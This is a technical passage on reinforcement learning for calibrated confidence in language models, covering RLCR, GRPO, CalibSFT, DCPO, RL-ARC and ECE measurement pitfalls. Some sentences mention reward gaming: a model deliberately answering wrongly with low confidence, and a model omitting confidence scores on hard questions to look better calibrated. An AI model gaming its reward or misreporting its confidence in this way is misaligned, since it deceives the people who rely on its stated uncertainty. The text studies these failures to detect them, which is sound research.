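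Suppose the model states confidence *q* and all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The answer counts for every threshold below *q*, so those thresholds contribute *q* if it is right and −*q* if it is wrong. For thresholds above *q*, the program treats the question as declined, which contributes

$$\int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = q - q^2.$$

A right answer therefore earns 2*q* − *q*², which equals 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong answer earns −*q*². This is the RLCR reward, so the reward can be read as the average score a model would get from users who accept different levels of risk, when the model doesn't know which user will read the answer.

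A reward based on a single threshold teaches a model less than one averaged over many thresholds. Damani and colleagues tested a reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This reward only teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%. When they told the trained model never to decline and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained only for correctness.

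Tan and colleagues prove that the two approaches produce the same family. Every reward that meets their conditions at least weakly is a weighted average of the original penalties over thresholds, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers. In their construction, the weight on threshold *t* is (1 − *t*)*s*(*t*). A weight of 2(1 − *t*) gives RLCR, and equal weights give the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid penalizes overconfidence so severely because a wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 99%, so equal weights make the strictest thresholds count heavily.

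A different weighting produces a safe log reward. Wu and colleagues gave more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, and limited confidence to the range from a small value ε to 1 − ε. The average is then

$$f(q) = \frac{\ln(q/\varepsilon)}{L}, \qquad g(q) = \frac{\ln\bigl((1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)}{L}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At the lowest allowed confidence, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so the reward only just passes the safety check. At the highest, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Apart from a constant, this is the earlier log reward with a bonus of 1 and the log score multiplied by 1/*L*, which is about 0.22 if ε is 1%.

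The log score is therefore safe to use if the confidence range has limits and the bonus for right answers is large enough relative to the log term. Tan and colleagues tested a version with a multiplier of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%. Accuracy was 20.9% on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions and 53.3% on the easy DeepMath problems, practically the same as with the correctness reward. *Rewarding Doubt* also limits the effect of extreme confidences, but its reward has no bonus for right answers, so it needs another way to protect accuracy.

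Wu and colleagues compared their log reward with the RLCR reward on two sets of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids fixed bins.

| Reward and test | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, AIME 2024 | 70.5% | 0.223 | 0.877 |
| RLCR reward, AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.955 |
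| Log reward, AIME 2024 | 70.1% | 0.075 | 0.894 |
| Correctness only, AIME 2025 | 60.8% | 0.301 | 0.886 |
| RLCR reward, AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 0.077 | 0.951 |
| Log reward, AIME 2025 | 63.8% | 0.084 | 0.900 |

The RLCR reward gave better calibration and discrimination on both AIME sets. The log reward did better on a measure of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers changes when the program withholds low-confidence answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds. This fits the log reward's heavier penalties for confident mistakes, and it could be the better choice where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. The comparison is only suggestive, because each set has just 30 problems and the researchers used different reinforcement learning algorithms for the two rewards.

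## Running the reinforcement learning: results and failures

A safe reward makes honest confidence the best strategy, but whether training reaches that strategy depends on the starting model, the questions, and the confidences the model happens to try. Damani and colleagues describe their RLCR experiments in enough detail to follow one run from start to finish.

### One training run

The run started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. HotpotQA normally supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. The researchers cut this to eight. A third of the questions kept both relevant paragraphs, a third kept one, and a third kept neither, so the model could answer some questions from the text and had to guess at others. A program marked an answer right only if it matched the answer key exactly.

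The prompt told the model to write four labeled parts in order:

1. its reasoning
2. a short final answer
3. an analysis of what could be wrong or ambiguous, without trying to fix it
4. a confidence between 0 and 1

A separate reward encouraged the model to keep to this format.

One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but both relevant paragraphs were missing. The trained model answered "French", based on the French and Italian films mentioned in the remaining text. It wrote in its analysis that no paragraph gave his nationality, and it stated 40% confidence. The answer key has "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching counts "French" as wrong. A model trained only for correctness answered "American".

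The training algorithm was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of *G* responses (32 in this run), and a program computes the reward $r_i$ of each one. The algorithm then compares each response with the group average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Training makes every token in a response more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues left this step out because they thought omitting the division might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration.

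Suppose a group has four responses about the capital of Australia:

| Response | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 90% | 0.99 | +0.72 |
| Canberra, 60% | 0.84 | +0.57 |
| Sydney, 30% | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Sydney, 80% | −0.64 | −0.92 |

Training favors the answer Canberra over Sydney and discourages a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one. The correctness and calibration parts of the reward both rose steadily over one pass through the questions.

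### Results against a classifier and a probe

The researchers compared RLCR with a model trained only for correctness, and with two ways of adding confidence to that model afterward. One was a classifier made by fine-tuning a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict from the question and the response whether the answer was right. The other was a linear probe on the model's final layer. The table gives results on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs included, and averages over six other question sets.

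| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only RL, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only RL, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness-only RL, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
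| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about three points. The classifier is nearly as good as RLCR on that dataset but requires running a second large model. RLCR's advantage in discrimination is larger on the other sets. Its higher accuracy on those sets comes mostly from MATH-500 and GSM8K, where it beat the correctness-only model by six to seven points.

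An average ECE of 0.21 is still high, and it combines opposite errors. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, RLCR was right 91% of the time but had an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, so the model was mostly underconfident. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. If nearly all the calibration error on each set went in one direction, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of only 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The correctness-only model had a much better ECE on CommonsenseQA (0.09) only because it always stated very high confidence and the questions were easy.

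RLCR gave similar results when training started from OLMo-2-7B, reducing the HotpotQA ECE from 0.38 to 0.09. The gains were smaller with Qwen3-8B, where the ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

### Separating the reward from the written analysis

RLCR gives the model a different reward and also has it write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and the correctness-only model to write one.

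| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only RL | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only RL, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. The analysis helps both models a little, but it more than doubles the length of responses on HotpotQA and makes them over 50% longer on the other datasets. However, the RLCR model in the third row wrote analyses throughout training and skipped them only in the test, so the experiment doesn't show that training without analyses would work as well.

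The researchers also checked whether the analyses contained useful information. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness, either from RLCR responses with the confidence removed or from the correctness-only model's responses. The smaller classifiers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did better with the RLCR responses. The 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with both, which suggests that a large enough model can detect the same signs of error in the solution itself.

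### Confidences that sum to more than one

If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should sum to at most 100%. You can check this without an answer key. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If a model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 55% and Melbourne 20%, the sum is 135%, so at least one number must be too high.

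On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's total confidence across contradictory answers to the same question clustered around 100%. On question sets outside its training data, the total exceeded 100%, though by much less than the correctness-only model's, so the RLCR model can still be confident in two contradictory answers.

The model's confidence in a single answer was more stable. When it wrote several analyses of the same answer, its confidence usually varied little, and averaging the values improved the Brier score only modestly. Weighting the votes for each answer by stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

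One possible fix is to make the model consider competing answers together. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. For questions with one right answer, a format reward also requires the confidences to sum to at most 100%. In a medical example, the trained model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

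This makes the numbers in one response consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong. In the medical example, they leave no probability for a diagnosis outside the list. Listing several answers can also make the first one less accurate. On a set of medical diagnosis questions, the first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On modified HotpotQA questions, it was right slightly more often than ordinary RLCR, 19% compared with 17%.

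### Math training and a warm-up that backfired

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 problems from Big-Math, keeping only those with numerical answers so that a program could grade them reliably. The model learned to write generic analyses that rarely mentioned specific steps of the solution. To improve them, the researchers tried a supervised warm-up before the reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger open reasoning model, write analyses of the base model's solutions to 500 problems, then fine-tuned the base model on the result. The examples contained no confidence scores.

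The table shows averages over three math sets and five other sets.

| Method | Math: accuracy | Math: AUROC | Math: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only RL | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Correctness-only RL, classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
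| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| The same, with an added instruction | 72.5% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Without the warm-up, RLCR was clearly worse than the classifier at separating right from wrong math answers. The warm-up closed that gap and also gave the best calibration on the other sets, but accuracy on those sets fell to 43.8%, below the untrained base model's 47.8%.

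The warm-up had taught the model to write unrelated numbers in the answer section, often after it had worked out the right answer. The researchers first suspected that the model had forgotten what it knew, but its responses showed that it had mostly kept its knowledge. Accuracy recovered to 49.8% when they added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer section if a question has nothing to do with math.

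Damani and colleagues attribute this behavior to the long training on math. That can't be the full explanation, because the model trained on the same problems without the warm-up didn't behave this way. The instruction also reversed part of the calibration gain, raising ECE on the other sets from 0.18 to 0.21.

### When a model always states high confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per math question from three open models, including Qwen3-8B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidences clustered at a few high values, even for wrong answers.

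Their analysis shows why this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence value *i*, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value, and *J* the model's average reward. The gradient on the internal score that sets $\pi_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

so a value the model rarely writes gets only a small push, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 responses and "50%" in the other one. The push toward "50%" is then about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote both equally often. In a group of eight responses, "50%" would appear only about 8% of the time.

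In their tests, RLCR and two related methods reduced ECE during training, but AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models seemed to shift among a few common confidence values to match average accuracy instead of learning which answers were right. This may also explain Damani and colleagues' weak result with Qwen3-8B. The problem is less severe than the training curves suggest, though, since RLCR raised average AUROC on the final math tests from 0.72 to 0.82 without any fix.

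Wang and colleagues' repair, *CalibSFT*, is a supervised stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and grade them.
2. Label each response with the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that are right and the response's own grade (1 or 0).
3. Draw the same number of examples for each label from 0% to 100%.
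4. Fine-tune on the confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

If 20% of the responses about Australia's capital are right, "Canberra" gets a label of 60% and "Sydney" gets 10%. The labels still average 20% over all the responses, but they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which the plain share correct does not. The third step matters because 61% of the labels were exactly 0% or 100%. Cacioli's model, trained on similarly lopsided labels, learned to state almost only the two extremes. The fourth step keeps low labels in the training data without teaching the model wrong solutions.

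The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement learning methods, each with and without CalibSFT. The table gives averages over eight sets of math questions and eight sets of other questions.

| Method | Math: ECE | Other sets: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
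| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

All the averages improved, and accuracy rose by a little over one point. Results were less consistent on individual datasets, where ECE fell in 61 of 80 comparisons. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, DCPO raised ECE from 0.02 to 0.14 but also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76. The original model's confidences had clustered around its accuracy of 83%, so they were well calibrated on average but not much use for finding mistakes.

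CalibSFT doesn't replace reinforcement learning. On its own, it cut ECE on the other sets from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Unlike the warm-up with DeepSeek-R1's analyses, it didn't reduce accuracy outside math.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training a model for accuracy works against training it for calibration. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more probable also raises the model's average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering that average, and they prove that the two gradients conflict in this case.

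The proof is weaker than it sounds, because its formula for the calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on average when right and 85% when wrong. If ten of every hundred responses change from wrong to right, accuracy rises by ten points but average confidence by only one, so overconfidence shrinks by nine points. This is why correctness-only training reduced ECE on HotpotQA in Damani and colleagues' run. RLCR's theorem also shows that the most accurate answer with calibrated confidence earns the highest reward, so any conflict between accuracy and calibration must arise during training, before the model reaches that optimum.

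A more convincing reason to separate the two goals is that GRPO applies one number to the whole response. In the example with four responses, "Canberra, 60%" got less reinforcement than "Canberra, 90%", and so did its reasoning and answer tokens, even though they may have been equally good.

Ma and colleagues' method, *DCPO* (decoupled calibration policy optimization), applies only the correctness reward to the reasoning and answer tokens and only the calibration reward to the confidence tokens, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The calibration reward compares the stated confidence both with the response's own grade and with the share of right answers in its group, which is a steadier target than a single grade.

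On five math benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO was as accurate as it was when trained only for correctness. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training. RLCR's accuracy was 4.3% lower.

Other studies have compared RLCR with correctness-only training and found anything from a slight gain to a large loss. One of them, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), proposes another alternative to RLCR.

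| Study | Model and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, math | 59.5% | 52.1% |

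Three of the studies trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on math but still found different losses, so the loss seems to depend on details of the training rather than on an unavoidable conflict. The two studies that propose a replacement for RLCR report the larger losses. Their results may be right for their own settings, but a developer would have to measure the loss on their own model.

Wang and colleagues also found no clear advantage for DCPO in their rerun. Without CalibSFT, DCPO had a slightly better math ECE than RLCR (0.12 compared with 0.14), a worse AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.82), and about the same accuracy.

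### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC keeps RLCR's reward but asks the model for two confidences, one that its reasoning is sound and one that its answer is right. If *r* is the confidence in the reasoning and *q* the confidence in the answer, the reward is RLCR's minus a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (q - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

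The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each part. The first part discourages a model from stating high confidence in an answer when it has low confidence in the reasoning behind it. The second penalizes confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, without anyone grading the reasoning itself.

Lee and Lee trained models on Big-Math. The table compares correctness-only training, RLCR and RL-ARC, in that order.

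| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9 / 54.8 / 56.5% | 0.45 / 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.22 / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other sets | 47.6 / 46.0 / 47.3% | 0.50 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1% | 0.66 / 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other sets | 47.2 / 51.0 / 51.6% | 0.55 / 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 |

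RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in every row. With Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost, and with the Llama model it recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on math, reaching 56.7%.

Some of the improvement in ECE may come from a bias toward low confidence, because the combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both weights equal λ and the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is highest when the model states

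$$q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}, \qquad r = pq.$$

With λ = 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating about 58% confidence in its answer and 40% in its reasoning. Understating confidence lowers ECE when a model would otherwise be overconfident, as these models usually are on unfamiliar questions, but would raise it for a model that was already calibrated.

Two results fit this explanation. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE on the other sets improved from 0.20 to 0.16 but the AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the confidences were lower but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Lee and Lee tested each part of the penalty separately on those sets, the penalty on wrong answers alone gave an ECE of 0.15, better than the full method, while the penalty on right answers alone gave 0.21, about the same as RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, though, discrimination improved too, so a general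 lowering of confidence can't explain the whole gain.

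## Testing the trained model on new questions and tasks

Several of the trained models lowered their ECE partly by stating lower confidence on every question. This works well on questions similar to the training questions, because the model's average accuracy on them is about the same. A useful test therefore changes both the questions and the way the model expresses its confidence.

### A test procedure

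Run the original and the trained model on the same questions and grade both. Four checks catch most failures:

1. Use new questions of the trained kind. If the model does much worse on these than on the training questions, it has memorized outcomes. If its Brier score is no better than that of a constant confidence equal to its average accuracy, it has learned only the average difficulty of its training set.
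2. Use other kinds of questions, some easier and some harder than the training set. A model that has learned only the average difficulty will be underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones.
3. Ask for confidence in another format, such as words, or a choice between two questions. A model that has only learned to write certain numbers in a certain place will fail.
4. Compare accuracy before and after training at each level of difficulty. This catches damage to the answers, including confidence reward hacking.

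ECE doesn't show whether a model overstates or understates its confidence, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the average of $p_i - y_i$, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. This average should be close to zero on each set separately, because overconfidence on one set can cancel underconfidence on another when the sets are pooled.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the RLCR reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 on their pooled evaluation, but the results look less uniform across individual question sets. The average confidences in this table are calculated from their separate averages for right and wrong answers.

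| Test set | Accuracy after training | Average confidence after training | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14% | 23% | 0.54 → 0.09 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 44% | 0.41 → 0.16 |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 38% | 0.46 → 0.09 |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 50% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 48% | 0.24 → 0.21 |

Accuracy varies by 54 points across the sets, but average confidence varies by only 27. On TriviaQA, training replaced overconfidence with underconfidence, so the ECE barely changed. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% fell from 94% to 0.6%, which would look like a great success if considered alone.

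Wang and colleagues found the same weakness within math. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The accuracy check matters even for a reward that is safe in theory. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR improved the calibration of Llama-3.2-3B but left it less accurate than correctness-only training did. The paper attributes this to the model deliberately giving wrong answers with low confidence. RLCR's reward never makes such answers more rewarding than an honest attempt, so the reward's weak incentive to improve on hard questions seems at least as likely a cause.

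Some responses also contain no readable confidence score. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over all responses but calculates confidence measures only over those with a valid score. That is reasonable if the tester also reports how many scores are missing. Otherwise, a model that leaves out the score on hard questions could look better calibrated than it is.

### How bins and sample size distort ECE

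Suppose a model states 82% confidence on 50 answers and gets 47 right, then states 88% on another 50 and gets 38 right. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 80% to 90%. Average confidence and accuracy there are both 85%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups separate. Their accuracies are 94% and 76%, each 12 points away from the stated confidence, so the ECE is 0.12. Combining the groups in one bin also hides that the model was more confident in the less accurate group.

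Narrower bins have the opposite problem. Each holds fewer answers, so chance inflates the ECE more. If a perfectly calibrated model states 5% confidence on ten answers, 15% on another ten, and so on up to 95%, the accuracy in each of the ten bins will differ from the stated confidence by chance. ECE counts these differences regardless of direction, so they don't cancel out. The ECE averages about 0.10 with these 100 answers, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000, although the true calibration error is zero.

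This bias can hide part of the benefit of training. If an untrained model always gives 95% confidence, all its answers fall in one bin, and chance adds little to its ECE. Once training spreads its answers across the whole scale, each bin holds fewer of them, so chance adds more.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects the expected calibration error (ECE) on WinoBias, a test of gender bias, by drawing 100 subsets of each size. With 50 items, the ECE averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038. With 500 items, it averaged 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The 0.008 is too low because the full set has only 771 items, so the subsets of 500 overlap heavily. The standard deviation across independent samples of 500 would be about 0.013.

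The choice of bins can also change which method looks best. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared recalibrated stated confidence with an internal probe on 842 questions. With 15 bins, stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE (0.037 compared with 0.050), but with 10 bins the difference almost disappeared (0.033 compared with 0.034). The probe had the better Brier score (0.152 compared with 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, and in nine of the ten test conditions it never rose above 50%.

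The paper limited this comparison to questions for which every method produced a score. The full data contained 1,166 stated confidences but 2,400 probe scores, so a pooled ECE would have compared the methods on different questions.

Models' use of round numbers also makes the ECE depend on the choice of bins. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) first used 15 bins of equal width, then 15 bins with equal numbers of answers. The change raised the median ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. Both models repeatedly state a few round numbers, and bins with equal numbers of answers have to split up identical confidences that equal-width bins keep together. Splitting a bin can only raise the ECE or leave it unchanged, so some of the increase is probably chance variation between answers with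 the same confidence.

Two other measures avoid a fixed number of bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a smoothed ECE alongside the ordinary one, replacing bins with a gradual weighting of nearby confidences. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Neither measure makes a small test set reliable. It is safer to choose the bins before looking at the results, and to estimate uncertainty by redrawing the test questions at random many times and recomputing the difference between the two models each time.

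### Transfer to new subjects and to comparisons

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested whether trained confidence carries over to new subjects and to a different way of expressing it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 mini and the open Llama-3.1-70B on two tasks. In the single-question task, the model answers a question and states a confidence between 0 and 1. In the comparison task, it sees two questions, chooses the one it is more likely to get right, and then answers both.

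The training questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The researchers built the training examples as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each question, and record the most frequent answer and the share of samples that agree with it.
2. Map that share to measured accuracy, as Hager and colleagues did. On MMLU-Pro, 80% agreement might correspond to 35% accuracy.
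3. Add random noise of up to five points, so that the model doesn't learn a handful of fixed values.
4. For the single-question task, train the model to write the most frequent answer and this confidence. For the comparison task, pair up questions and train it to choose the one with more agreement.

They used 2,000 single questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, 800 from TriviaQA, and 2,000 pairs from each set.

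Single-question training worked well on new questions from the same three sets. GPT-4.1 mini's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.04 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.75 to 0.06 on GSM8K and from 0.42 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.77 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.86 on TriviaQA.

The ECE figures exaggerate the benefit for ordinary use. The researchers removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which cut the accuracy of the most frequent answer on GSM8K from 46% to 23%. The model also had to answer with only an integer, without written working. The training and test questions went through the same selection, so a model could remove most of its calibration error just by stating lower numbers, though this can't explain the AUROC gains.

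The next table gives results on three datasets not used in training: TruthfulQA with two options per question, MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). Each cell shows the ECE, then the AUROC. The columns show what the model was trained on.

| Model and test | Untrained | Single questions | Comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, TruthfulQA | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.76 |
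| GPT-4.1 mini, MetaMedQA | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.75 | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LegalBench | 0.33 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.15 / 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 0.08 / 0.66 | 0.18 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MetaMedQA | 0.27 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.05 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LegalBench | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.64 | 0.32 / 0.62 | 0.03 / 0.71 |

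Single-question training improved calibration on medicine and law, but made it worse on TruthfulQA for both models. The likely reason is that TruthfulQA is easier. GPT-4.1 mini got about 80% of its questions right, compared with between 20% and 50% of the test questions in the three trained domains, so it probably became underconfident on TruthfulQA. The earlier methods failed on easy questions in the same way, including RLCR on CommonsenseQA and ADVICE on SciQ.

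Comparison training did little to improve stated confidence. ECE did not improve, as expected from training that included no confidence numbers, but AUROC hardly improved either. Single-question training helped just as little with comparisons. This table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the question whose sampled answers agreed more, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and test | Untrained | Single questions | Comparisons | Both |
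|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MetaMedQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LegalBench | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MetaMedQA | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LegalBench | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

There are a few exceptions. For example, after single-question training, GPT-4.1 mini got better at choosing the MetaMedQA question it went on to answer correctly (0.66 to 0.74).

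Training on both tasks gave the broadest gains. Compared with single-question training, it raised the AUROC of stated confidence over the three new sets together from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama. It also made GPT-4.1 mini better at comparisons than comparison training alone (0.67 to 0.73), but made Llama slightly worse (0.69 to 0.66).

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines instead of using one internal signal for both. But the failure to transfer could also come partly from when the model answers. In the comparison task, it chooses before answering either question, while in the single-question task it writes its answer first.

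Variety in the training questions also mattered. GPT-4.1 mini trained on TriviaQA alone still had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.20 on MMLU-Pro. If all of that was overconfidence, its average confidence was 44% on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 6%, and 46% on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was 26%. Both confidence levels are close to its 50% accuracy on TriviaQA, so it seems to have learned mostly how difficult trivia questions are. The same training also cut its GSM8K accuracy from 21% to 6%, a drop that an average over all the tests would have hidden.

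The version trained on MMLU-Pro alone adapted better. By the same reasoning, it stated about 35% confidence on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, its average confidence was within four percentage points of its 49% accuracy.

### What the training changes inside the model

Before calibration training, a model's stated confidence may have little connection to its internal information about its own accuracy. The most direct evidence comes from Miao and Ungar, who used linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the directions representing stated confidence and accuracy were nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of the probes' weights, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They found the same separation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

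The confidence direction controls how much confidence the model states. When the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from Mistral-7B's activations, average stated confidence on math questions fell from 65% to 23%, and when they added the same multiple instead, it rose to 99%.

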